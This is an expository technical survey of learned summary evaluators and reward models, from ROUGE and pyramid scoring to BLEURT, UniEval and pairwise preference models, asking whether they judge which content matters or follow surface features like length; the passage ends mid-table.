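# Learned Summary Evaluators and Whether They Judge What Content Matters

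## Importance, quality ratings and how an evaluator is tested

A learned summary evaluator is a model trained to score the quality of summaries, usually using scores that people gave to other summaries. Researchers use these models to rank summarisation systems, and developers use them as reward models, either to train a summariser or to choose among its drafts. Because a summary omits most of its source, both uses assume that its score should depend on whether it kept the right content. Learned evaluators may assess this, or they may respond to features that tend to accompany good content, such as length or copied wording. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires some concepts from older research on summary evaluation.

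### Why a summary needs a judgement of importance

A fluent, accurate text can still be a poor summary. If an article reports that a bridge is closing and the summary describes the bridge's history, every sentence may be true, but the reader misses the news. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, treats selecting important information as the core of summarisation, and writing readable prose as a problem common to all text generation.

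Peyrard treats importance as a guide to what a summary should discard. It depends on how prominent a piece of information is in the source (d) and how much of it the reader already knows (k). Peyrard derives a weight proportional to dᵅ/kᵝ, where α and β set how much each factor counts. A fact that dominates the article but that every reader knows gets a low weight. When many facts have similar weights, many different selections are about equally good, which is one reason a source rarely has a single correct summary. Because importance depends partly on the reader, anyone who scores a summary has to make assumptions about what the reader knows.

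Earlier summarisers estimated importance from proxies such as how often a topic recurs in the source. Peyrard objects that these proxies merely correlate with importance in the standard datasets, and the same objection applies to evaluators.

### Why word overlap fell short

People can judge summaries, but slowly. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly competition for summarisation systems, would take over 3,000 hours. ROUGE replaces the judges with a count of shared words. Someone first writes a reference summary, and a program then computes:

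ROUGE-N = (word sequences of length N that the candidate shares with the reference) ÷ (all word sequences of length N in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE is a reference-based measure because it needs a human summary; reference-free measures do not.

Lin's example shows how crude the count can be. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one word pair with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. Lin's package also includes ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the right order and gives the two different scores.

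Early results were nonetheless good on single-article summaries from DUC 2002, where systems' average ROUGE-1 scores correlated at 0.98 with human coverage scores (1 would be perfect agreement). Summaries of several articles were harder to evaluate. On hundred-word summaries from DUC 2001, the correlation was only 0.48 when ROUGE-1 used one reference and did not filter out common words. The coverage scores also measured something narrow, since judges estimated how much of one human summary each candidate expressed.

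Deutsch and Roth (2020) looked at which words produce the matches in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*. They used summaries from a 2008 competition in which experts had marked the phrases that state the same fact. On average, only 25% of a ROUGE-1 score came from words in such phrases, even when every ambiguity was resolved in ROUGE's favour. For BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context, the figure was 15%. Most of the matches were noun phrases and function words. On this evidence, a high score mainly indicates that two summaries are about the same subject.

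ROUGE also often ranks newer systems in the wrong order. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected expert ratings of summaries from recent neural systems. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) used these ratings to check how often a metric scores the worse of two systems higher. ROUGE did so in about 30% of pairs, compared with about 7% for a fresh sample of human ratings. Nearly all of ROUGE's error was bias, which a larger test set would not remove.

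If a fixed formula agrees poorly with human judgements, an obvious remedy is to train an evaluator on those judgements. S³, an early learned evaluator, takes ROUGE and similar scores as inputs and learns from human judgements how to combine them. Later evaluators process the text itself with a pretrained language model. Human ratings are attractive training data because they can reflect anything a reader cares about, including importance, but a single rating mixes importance with everything else the rater noticed.

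### Content units and the pyramid score

Testing whether an evaluator responds to the importance of content requires a measure of importance that is not based on a general impression. The usual choice is the pyramid method. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed it in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), and Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown described it at length in *The Pyramid Method* (2007).

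Several people each write a summary of the same source. Annotators then compare the summaries and mark content units, which are statements of fact, no longer than a clause, that writers may word differently. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. In one example from Nenkova and colleagues, all six writers mention that a manager named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has weight 6. Three give the date, March 1993, so that unit has weight 3. Typically a few units have the top weights and many appear in only one summary, which gives the pyramid its shape.

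To score a new summary, annotators find the units it contains and add up their weights. They then divide by the best total that a summary with the same number of units could have reached:

P = D ÷ Max

D is the sum of the weights of the summary's units, where a unit that no human writer used has weight zero. Max is the highest D possible for a summary of X units, found by taking X units from the top of the pyramid down. If |Tᵢ| is the number of units with weight i, and j is the lowest weight among the X units taken, then Max = Σ i·|Tᵢ| + j·(X − Σ|Tᵢ|), where both sums run over the weights above j.

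In an invented example, four people summarise an article about a bridge. All four say the council is closing the bridge, three say repairs will take two years, one says the bridge opened in 1931, and one says a local firm built it. The whole pyramid has one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3, three of weight 2 and eight of weight 1. For a summary of two units, Max is 4 × 1 + 3 × (2 − 1) = 7.

| | Closure summary | History summary |
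|---|---|---|
| Text | The council is closing the bridge. Repairs will take two years. | The bridge first opened in 1931. A local firm built it. |
| Words | 11 | 11 |
| Content units | 2 | 2 |
| Weights | 4 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Pyramid score | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 | 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 |
| Overall rating, 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |

The equal ratings are also invented, but they are plausible. Both texts are short, fluent, accurate and about the bridge, so a rater who gives a single mark for quality may see little difference between them. Rating each quality separately helps, but averaging the marks loses much of the benefit. Suppose the history summary earns 5 for fluency, coherence and accuracy but 2 for relevance, while the closure summary earns 5 for all four. The averages are 4.25 and 5, a difference of only 0.75 even though the history summary left out the news.

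Nenkova and colleagues also define a recall version, in which X is the average number of units in the human summaries. If that average were four, Max would be 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12, and the two bridge summaries would score 0.58 and 0.17. This version does not give a high score to a summary that includes important units but too few of them.

The method assumes that the writers are equally capable and that their agreement is a sign of importance, although they may agree because they share a habit, such as relying on the opening of an article. It also needs enough writers. Nenkova and colleagues found that with one reference, the same summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on whose reference they used. They found that four or five references gave reasonably stable scores, and they advise treating differences below 0.06 as no difference.

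That requirement is a problem for modern data. CNN/DailyMail, a widely used collection of news articles, has one reference summary per article, so every content unit has the same weight. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) and *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) therefore report the unweighted share of the reference's units that a summary contains. If the only reference for the bridge article included all four facts, the closure and history summaries would score the same. An unweighted score measures agreement with one writer's selection, which is weaker evidence about importance than a full pyramid.

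### Importance and overall quality in real ratings

Some rating schemes are meant to isolate content. In the SummEval data, experts gave separate marks for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, where relevance meant selecting important content. Other schemes use a single overall mark, such as DUC's "responsiveness" score, which an assessor typically gave after reading the source and the summary.

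Overall judgements and content-unit scores can diverge considerably. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) compared expert responsiveness with pyramid scores across the systems in two DUC competitions. The correlation was 0.81 on the 2005 data and 0.60 on the 2006 data, which they consider more typical. When they compared rank orders, the 2006 correlation was 0.40.

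Liu and colleagues found a wider gap on CNN/DailyMail. They asked crowd workers to rate how well summaries from twelve systems covered the salient information in the source. Across systems, these ratings correlated at 0.926 with ratings from workers who had not seen the source, at 0.875 with summary length, and at −0.093 with the content-unit score. The −0.093 should be read with caution, because Liu and colleagues had adjusted the content-unit score to be unrelated to length, which lowers its correlation with any rating that follows length, and because the units came from a single reference. The 0.926 is harder to discount, since workers who have not seen the source can hardly judge what a summary left out.

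### How researchers measure agreement

Studies of evaluators mostly report a correlation between the evaluator's scores and human scores. Three versions are common, and all run from −1 (exact opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (full agreement). Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of scores, so only the order matters. Kendall's is the share of item pairs that the two sets of scores order the same way, minus the share they order differently. ROUGE-1 reached a Kendall correlation of 0.41 for relevance on SummEval, which means that, if there are no ties, the metric and the experts order about 70% of pairs of systems the same way.

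Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers. When Nenkova and colleagues included only the automatic systems in the DUC 2005 data, correlations between the measures went as low as 0.77. When they added the human summarisers, who scored far higher than any machine, every correlation rose above 0.92. Much of a metric's correlation can therefore come from separating very good summaries from poor ones.

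It also matters what the items are. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the standard definitions. For system-level agreement, one averages each system's scores over all the sources and then correlates the averages across systems. For summary-level agreement, one takes a single source, correlates the scores of the different systems' summaries of it, and averages the result over sources. A small invented case shows how far apart the two can be:

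| | Article 1: people | Article 1: evaluator | Article 2: people | Article 2: evaluator | Average: people | Average: evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 |
| System B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| System C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

When scores are averaged across the articles, the evaluator ranks the systems exactly as people do, and all three correlations equal 1. The correlation is also 1 within article 1 but −1 within article 2, so summary-level agreement, which is the average of the two, is 0.

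Real metrics show a similar but less extreme pattern. Liu and colleagues tested SummaQA, which measures whether a summary helps a model answer questions about the source. On CNN/DailyMail, its Kendall correlation with content-unit scores was 0.73 at the system level and 0.12 at the summary level. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) tried a simple method that splits the reference into sentences and has a model check whether the candidate implies each one. On a set of very short news summaries, its Pearson correlation with human content-unit scores was 0.97 for systems and 0.37 for summaries. System-level correlations can be higher because averaging over many articles cancels errors that favour no particular system. However, Bhandari and colleagues found that most metrics compared individual summaries better than systems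 when the systems only extracted sentences.

Which level matters depends on how the evaluator is used. Someone choosing between two summarisers can tolerate errors that average out across summaries. In a reward model, those errors still matter because training or selection acts on the scores of individual drafts.

Even system-level correlations can overstate how good a metric is. Liu and colleagues sorted pairs of systems into six equal-sized groups by how much their content-unit scores differed. ROUGE-1 ordered every pair correctly in the four groups with the largest differences, but in the group with the smallest, its Kendall correlation was 0.09, little better than guessing. The correlations are also usually computed from a small number of systems. When Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly resampled the systems and articles in three datasets at random, the correlations varied widely. Small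 differences between two evaluators' correlations are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### What a good fit leaves open

An evaluator that passes these tests and agrees closely with human ratings still may not have learned to judge importance. Deutsch and Roth point out that a metric may measure some other aspect of a summary that happens to correlate with the ratings. For example, when they reduced ROUGE to matching noun phrases, which convey the topic but hardly ever a whole statement, its system-level correlation with responsiveness fell only from 0.80 to 0.79.

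The problem arises because important content and surface features occur together. A surface feature is anything one can measure without judging what matters in the source, such as length, the position of the copied sentences, or the copying rate (the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source). Among the twelve systems that Liu and colleagues studied, the one with the longest summaries (78 words on average) included 44% of the reference's content units, while the one with the shortest (56 words) included 36%. In such data, choosing by length and choosing by content often lead to the same summary. Other surface features can do as well as a purpose-built metric. In the SummEval results of Fabbri and colleagues, the share of repeated word pairs in a summary had a Kendall correlation of −0.46 with relevance, slightly stronger than ROUGE-1's 0.41.

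If ratings followed importance perfectly and length correlated with importance at 0.9, an evaluator that only counted words would also correlate with the ratings at 0.9. More test data of the same kind would give the same result. The two bridge summaries would reveal the problem, because they are equally long and the evaluator would have to give them the same score.

Such numbers are hard to interpret for a real learned evaluator such as S³. Deutsch and Roth found that its scores for individual summaries correlated at 0.92 with ROUGE-1 and at 0.63 with the pyramid score, while ROUGE-1 correlated with the pyramid score at 0.59. Although S³ was trained on human judgements, it apparently ended up close to the old metric. Some of that resemblance was built in, because S³ takes ROUGE scores as inputs, but one cannot tell how much from the correlations alone.

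Importance can also drop out before training starts. If raters reward length, an evaluator that fits their ratings faithfully will reward length too. Several kinds of evidence bear on where the failure lies, or whether there is one:

- Comparing the training ratings with content-unit scores shows whether the labels follow importance in the first place.
- Simple baselines, built from length or copying alone, show how much of the agreement needs no judgement of content. Comparing summaries of equal length serves the same purpose.
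- New systems, domains and languages can break the link between surface features and importance. A drop in agreement there is suggestive but ambiguous, since the evaluator may simply be unfamiliar with the vocabulary.
- Controlled edits change one thing at a time. An experimenter can replace a heavily weighted unit with a trivial one of the same length, or add words that carry no new information, and see whether the score moves as it should.
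- Training a summariser to maximise the score puts the evaluator under pressure. If the score keeps rising while people come to like the summaries less, the summariser has found something that the evaluator rewards and people do not.
- Methods that check content units one by one offer a direct comparison, provided the units carry weights. Without weights, they test whether a summary contains the same facts as a reference and leave open which of those facts mattered most.

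## How the evaluators are trained

To train an evaluator, developers choose which texts the model receives as input, which judgements it should reproduce (the labels), and how to measure its error (the loss). Training then gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the loss. A judgement of importance can enter through the labels, if raters rewarded the right content, or through the input, if someone has already picked out the important content and written it down as a reference. Published designs differ greatly in how far they allow either.

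### Regressions on measured features

The earliest learned evaluators work from a handful of numbers, called features, that a program computes for each summary, rather than from the text itself. A regression finds the feature weights that best predict human scores.

Louis and Nenkova (2013), in *Automatically Assessing Machine Summary Content Without a Gold Standard*, used only features that compare a summary with its source, which makes their evaluator reference-free. Their data came from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC, where 58 systems summarised 48 sets of ten news articles in 2008. They reasoned that a good summary should use words in similar proportions to its source. The feature that worked best, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the departure from this:

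JS(P, Q) = ½ [D(P‖A) + D(Q‖A)], with D(P‖A) = Σ p(w) · log₂(p(w) ÷ a(w))

P and Q are the shares of each word w in the source and in the summary, A is their average, and the sum runs over all words. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the texts have no words in common.

This measure equates importance with frequency. Suppose 80% of the words in the bridge article concern the closure and 20% concern the bridge's history. If each group is counted as a single word for simplicity, the divergence is 0.11 for the closure summary and 0.61 for the history summary, so the closure summary scores better. If the article announced the closure briefly and spent 80% of its words on history, the two values would swap, even though the news would be the same.

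The regression was trained on pyramid scores, so it could in principle learn which features go with important content, but the training helped little. Across the 2008 systems, its Spearman correlation with pyramid scores was 0.87, while the divergence alone, with no training, reached 0.88. When Louis and Nenkova trained the regression on all the 2008 data and tested it on the 2009 competition, it did slightly better than the divergence, at 0.77 against 0.74. A version of ROUGE with four human references reached 0.92.

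The references helped even more on individual sources. In the 2008 data, the regression's correlation with pyramid scores was statistically significant for 37 of the 48 sources, and ROUGE-2's for all 48. Louis and Nenkova conclude that a human reference contains information about importance that features of the source cannot replace. For example, word counts are likely to fail when the articles in a set express different opinions, because such articles repeat little. They add that if some feature could identify good content in every source, an ideal summariser would already exist.

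S³, whose scores resemble ROUGE so closely, is also a regression. Peyrard, Botschen and Gurevych (2017), in *Learning to Score System Summaries for Better Content Selection Evaluation*, trained it on the TAC summaries of 2008 and 2009, with either pyramid scores or responsiveness as the label. They began with a long list of features. Most compare the summary with the references or with the source, and a few measure repetition within the summary. The regression looks for the scoring function f that minimises

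Σᵢ Σⱼ [f(φ(sᵢⱼ)) − rᵢⱼ]²

where sᵢⱼ is the j-th summary of topic i, φ(sᵢⱼ) is its list of features and rᵢⱼ is its human score. What they really wanted was a good ranking within each topic, and they chose regression because it was simpler. Since human scores depend partly on the topic, they first adjusted them so that every topic had the same average.

The better of their two versions keeps only six features, all comparing the summary with the references: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, a variant of each that gives credit for words of similar meaning, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the references, computed for single words and for word pairs. The features based on the source were too weak to help. In the 2009 data, none had a summary-level Spearman correlation with pyramid scores above 0.32, compared with 0.69 for ROUGE-2 and 0.73 for the finished metric.

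These features limit what S³ can learn from the pyramid labels. Two summaries with the same six numbers get the same score, whatever facts they contain. The regression can learn to weight matching word pairs more heavily than matching single words, but it cannot learn that a bridge's closure matters more than who built it. Any such preference has to come from the references. With four references, content that several writers chose tends to produce more matches, which gives S³ a rough version of the pyramid's weights.

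The labels also cover a narrow range of quality. Peyrard and colleagues note that the competing systems rarely produced excellent summaries, and that the bad summaries usually had unrelated faults, such as being empty.

### Neural evaluators that compare with a reference

Neural evaluators replace hand-made features with a pretrained language model. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, built theirs on BERT, a model that represents text as vectors (lists of numbers). The input is a reference sentence followed by a candidate sentence. BERT produces one vector, v, for the pair as a whole, and a linear layer converts it into a predicted rating:

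ŷ = W·v + b

Training adjusts W, b and BERT itself to reduce the average of (y − ŷ)², where y is the human rating and ŷ is the predicted rating. If a person's rating is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.5, the squared error is 0.09.

Because human ratings were scarce, Sellam and colleagues first warmed the model up on synthetic data. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered copies. To make them, they blanked out words and let BERT fill the gaps, or translated a passage into another language and back. They also deleted words at random from some of the results. For each pair of original and copy, the model learned to predict nine signals:

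- the scores of three existing metrics: ROUGE, BERTScore, and BLEU, a word-overlap measure for translation
- four estimates of how likely one text is to be a back-translation of the other, using French and German
- whether the original implies the copy, contradicts it or does neither
- whether the copy came from back-translation or from filling gaps

After the warm-up, the model learned from human ratings of single translated news sentences. The ratings came from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The training sets ranged from 5,360 sentence pairs for the 2017 test to 147,691 for the 2019 test. The warm-up helped modestly, raising the average Kendall correlation with human ratings on the 2017 data from 0.598 to 0.625.

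None of these steps teaches the model to select content. A translation should keep everything in the original, so its raters do not have to decide what to leave out. Suppose the reference is "The council is closing the bridge, which a local firm built", and the two candidates are "The council is closing the bridge" and "A local firm built the bridge". Each contains six of the reference's eleven words, and the reference implies both, so these warm-up signals give no reason to prefer the first. Translation raters might penalise the loss of the main clause more heavily, and BLEURT could learn to do the same, but this is a judgement within one sentence, while a summariser has to choose among the many sentences of an article.

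BLEURT also never receives the source. It gives no credit for a fact that the reference omits, however important, and nothing indicates which facts in the reference are minor. Researchers still apply it to summaries. For example, *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports it as a measure of coverage. The result then depends on the text used as the reference.

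Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, turned evaluation into a series of yes-or-no questions. Their evaluator, UniEval, is a version of T5, a pretrained language model that generates text. It receives a question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", along with the texts concerned. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

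s = P("Yes") ÷ (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the score is 0.75. The remaining 0.2, which belongs to other words, does not affect the score. One model can score coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance because each uses a different question.

Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval to judge these four qualities using examples they generated by rule from CNN/DailyMail, 30,000 for each quality. Half are good summaries, for which the correct answer is "Yes", and half are damaged ones, for which it is "No". Experts rated the same qualities in SummEval, but Zhong and colleagues used human ratings only to test the finished model, because they considered it too expensive to collect enough of them for training.

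The type of damage depends on the quality. For fluency, the rule repeats, deletes or shuffles a run of words. For consistency, it introduces errors such as wrong numbers or names. For relevance, a search program finds similar summaries in the collection, and sentences from them replace several sentences of the reference. The rule for coherence is the same, except that it replaces only one sentence.

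Zhong and colleagues define relevance as containing only the important information from the source. However, their appendix shows that the relevance question is "Is this summary relevant to the reference?" and that the input is the summary and the reference, without the source. (The other three questions use no reference.) When a test set offers several references, they use only the first, so a fact gets no extra weight when several writers include it.

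To answer these training questions correctly, a model has to detect sentences that belong to another story, but it does not have to rank one true sentence from an article above another. For the bridge article, a negative example might contain a sentence about a bridge in a different town, but not the true and minor fact that a local firm built this one. UniEval might still give the history summary a low score for relevance, but it would do so because the summary differs from the reference, whose writer judged what was important.

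The near-identical rules for relevance and coherence also seem to produce similar evaluators. A version trained only on relevance examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.543 with the experts' coherence ratings, compared with 0.546 for a version trained only on coherence examples. This may be partly because the experts' own ratings of the two qualities tend to be correlated.

The model could also have learned to judge importance during its warm-up. Before training on the rule-made examples, T5 trained on 185,523 yes-or-no questions from other tasks, such as deciding whether one text implies another. For 60,000 of them, it had to decide whether a sentence was the first one in a given news article. Zhong and colleagues included this task because news articles tend to put their main points first, and hoped it would teach the model to capture an article's central idea.

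The wrong answers in this task are opening sentences from other articles. In one published example, a sentence about the footballer Diego Maradona accompanies an article about mortar fire, so the model can find the right answer by topic alone. A harder version would use later sentences from the same article as the wrong answers, although that might teach the model more about position than importance. When Zhong and colleagues left the task out, the correlation with relevance ratings fell only from 0.463 to 0.450, while the correlation with coherence ratings fell from 0.546 to 0.498.

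### Evaluators that take the source as input

An evaluator needs the source text to judge content selection without a reference. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, trained such an evaluator to serve as a reward. They used an existing collection of 2,500 summaries, with four system summaries and one human reference for each of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, and their average rating for overall quality served as the label.

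In the best version, BERT represents the article as one vector and the summary as another, and a small neural network turns the two into a score. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so it processes longer articles in overlapping pieces. Böhm and colleagues trained only the small network because they had so few ratings.

They compared two losses. One is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual rating, as in BLEURT. The other works on pairs of summaries of the same article. If the evaluator gives them scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the model's probability that people prefer summary i is

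P(i ≻ j) = exp(rᵢ) ÷ (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the summary that people actually rated higher. Five summaries form ten pairs, so the 500 articles yield up to 5,000 pairs.

Suppose people rate two summaries of an article at 0.9 and 0.7, and the evaluator gives them 0.3 and 0.1. The squared error is 0.36 for each, even though the evaluator has the order and the difference right. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change it. The evaluator therefore does not have to predict why some articles receive higher ratings than others, which doesn't matter when choosing among summaries of one article. With BERT, the pairwise loss gave a summary-level Spearman correlation of 0.505 with the ratings, and the squared error gave 0.487. The pairwise loss also did better,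 mostly by small margins, in the five other architectures that Böhm and colleagues tried.

Three of those architectures had a notion of importance built in. They computed the score as

R = 0.85 × (average similarity between the summary's sentences and the source's sentences) − 0.15 × (average squared similarity among the summary's own sentences)

The first term is meant to reward informative content and the second to discourage repetition. Like Louis and Nenkova's word frequencies, the first term relies on the assumption that content typical of the source is also important. The best of these versions reached a correlation of 0.396, well below that of the unconstrained network with BERT. That network may have learned a better guide to importance, or it may have relied on fluency or length.

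Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the pairwise approach on a much larger scale at OpenAI. They hired people to compare summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit and collected 64,832 comparisons. Their reward model starts out as a language model that they had already trained to write such summaries. They added a linear layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. The loss for one comparison is

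loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the pairwise loss of Böhm and colleagues in a different notation, because exp(rᵢ) ÷ (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) equals σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). If the preferred summary scores 1 point higher than the other, the model's probability for the labeller's choice is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Other gaps give these values:

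| Preferred summary's score minus the other's | Probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training corrects the model most on pairs it gets wrong. The correction is proportional to 1 minus the probability in the middle column, so a pair with a gap of −1 produces a correction almost three times as large as one with a gap of 1.

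Labellers also recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the training loss uses only which summary they chose. A summary rejected for leaving out the post's main point therefore gets the same kind of label as one rejected for a clumsy phrase. The model has to learn from many comparisons which differences usually determine labellers' choices.

This design still gives the evaluator more ways to learn which content matters than the other designs do. The labellers' instructions put the most weight on whether a summary represents the post well, and the model receives the full post in nearly every case. Before this training, the model had also learned to predict human-written summaries, so it may already have learned which parts of a post people tend to keep.

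The mix of comparisons also offers other cues. In about 28,000 of them, the post's author had written one of the two summaries. If labellers tended to prefer either the human or the machine summaries in these pairs, any consistent difference between human and machine writing would help predict their choices, whether or not it concerned content.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effects of data and model size by training reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. The models could have made these gains without getting better at judging which content matters.

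### When the better summary is usually the longer one

A model trained with the pairwise loss can often agree with labellers without judging content. In an invented example, labellers compare 1,000 pairs of summaries and always choose the one with better content. The chosen summary is the longer one in 800 pairs and the shorter one in the other 200. A rule that always picks the longer summary therefore agrees with the labellers 80% of the time.

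Suppose such a rule gives the longer summary a fixed lead of g points. Its average loss is −0.8 · log σ(g) − 0.2 · log σ(−g). The minimum is 0.50, reached when σ(g) = 0.8, which means a lead of about 1.39 points. A model that gives every summary the same score has a loss of 0.69, and a model that always puts the better content 3 points ahead has a loss of 0.05. Training therefore favours content over length, provided the model can identify the better content.

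Disagreement among labellers weakens this incentive. Suppose they choose the summary with better content in only 85% of pairs, regardless of length. A perfect judge of content then agrees with them 85% of the time. The length rule agrees with them 71% of the time, which is the sum of the pairs where the better summary is longer and they pick it (0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68) and the pairs where the better summary is shorter and they reject it (0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03).

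| | Labellers always choose better content | Labellers choose better content 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a perfect content judge | 100% | 85% |
| Agreement of the length rule | 80% | 71% |
| Agreement of the length rule where the better summary is shorter | 0% | 15% |
| Lowest loss of a perfect content judge | close to 0 | 0.42 |
| Lowest loss of the length rule | 0.50 | 0.60 |

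With noisy labels, switching completely from length to content would reduce the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.50 when the labels are clean. Length is also much easier to compute than importance, so a model trained on limited data may come to rely on it at least in part. Reporting results separately for pairs in which the better summary is shorter would reveal this reliance.

Length predicts the labellers' choices less well in the data of Stiennon and colleagues than in the example. When the same model had written both summaries, the labellers chose the longer one in 54% to 57% of pairs for Reddit posts and 62% for news articles. The training data also include pairs from different summarisers, whose lengths may differ more consistently. An evaluator can also combine length with copying and other surface features, so it can predict many choices even if each feature is weak on its own.

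### Criteria in place of labels

Some recent work judges summaries without training a model on ratings of them. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human-written and machine-generated training data, has a language model rank two summaries of a post according to written instructions. The instructions define coverage as conveying the post's central points and any details essential to understanding the poster's situation or question. They give less weight to polished sentences and none to capturing the poster's tone. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, included style among the criteria for their labellers, but ranked it as the least important.

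*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* also tests a prompted model that scores coverage from 1 to 5. A summary gets the lowest score if it includes none of the main points, a middle score if it includes about half, and the highest if it includes all of them.

A prompt of this kind contains an explicit instruction to score summaries by their content, whereas a reward model has to infer this from thousands of choices. But the language model still has to identify the central points of each post itself, using whatever it learned about importance in its earlier training. A scale based on the number of main points also treats them all as equally important, a weakness it shares with unweighted content units.

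## What raters were asked and how far they agree

An evaluator can learn to judge the importance of content from ratings only if the ratings reflect it. Whether they do depends on what raters were asked, and on whether they answered that question or reacted to something else about the summary. Agreement among raters is useful evidence, since people who judge the same property should usually give similar answers.

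### The wording of the questions

Google's *SEAHORSE* (2023) is a collection of 96,645 summaries of news articles and how-to guides in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Eight models of very different quality wrote most of them, and the rest are human references. Raters answered six questions about each summary with "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". They saw only the summary for the first three questions, which covered comprehensibility, repetition and grammar. They then saw the article and judged whether all the information in the summary came from it (attribution), whether the summary captured the main ideas, and whether it was concise.

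The table lists the two questions about content selection alongside the questions from three other collections. REALSumm is the set of content-unit judgements that Bhandari and colleagues published.

| Collection | Quality | Wording or rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Relevance | "selection of important content from the source" | 1 to 5 |
| *SEAHORSE* | Main ideas | "The summary captures the main idea(s) of the source article" | Yes, No or Unsure |
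| *SEAHORSE* | Conciseness | "The summary concisely represents the information in the source article" | Yes, No or Unsure |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Coverage | "how well does the summary cover the important information in the post?" | 1 to 7 |
| REALSumm | Content units | Can one infer this fact from the summary? | Present or not present |

The same summary can score differently on these questions. Suppose a bridge summary reports the closure and the two years of repairs, then adds that the bridge opened in 1931 and that a local firm built it. It deserves full marks for coverage because it captures all the main ideas. But it should lose marks for relevance, because the SummEval instructions told raters to penalise redundancy and excess information. That instruction also helps explain why the share of repeated word pairs tracked relevance slightly better than ROUGE-1 did.

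SEAHORSE's conciseness question should also catch the padding, but a "No" can reflect other faults. The instructions required raters to answer "No" whenever a summary contained unsupported information or missed the main ideas, and they did so in more than 99% of such cases. A model trained on these labels could therefore predict them fairly well by detecting unsupported information.

In three of the four collections, raters have to decide for themselves what is important. Stiennon and colleagues give the most guidance. They define important information as what a reader needs to understand the situation in the post, and say the summary should also match the post's purpose, such as asking for advice. However, they used the coverage scores only to assess finished summarisers. They trained their reward model on comparisons in which labellers weighed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness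 and style. The instructions ranked these qualities roughly by weight but gave no fixed rule for trading one against another.

REALSumm's raters judged which facts a summary conveyed, not how important those facts were. Bhandari and colleagues broke each reference summary into about ten facts, and four crowd workers marked which ones they could infer from a given summary. One reference, about a football match, yielded 13 facts, and the workers found seven of them in a system's summary. Every fact counted equally, so Bayern Munich's win over Porto had the same weight as Thomas Müller leading the celebrations with a megaphone.

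### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between raters of the same summary, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two answers drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

If half of all answers are "Yes" and half are "No", two random answers differ 50% of the time. If raters of the same summary differ 32% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.36. But if 90% of all answers are "Yes", two random answers differ only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so raters who agree on 82% of summaries have an alpha of 0.

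SEAHORSE collected extra ratings for some summaries, which gave these results:

| Question | Raters agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
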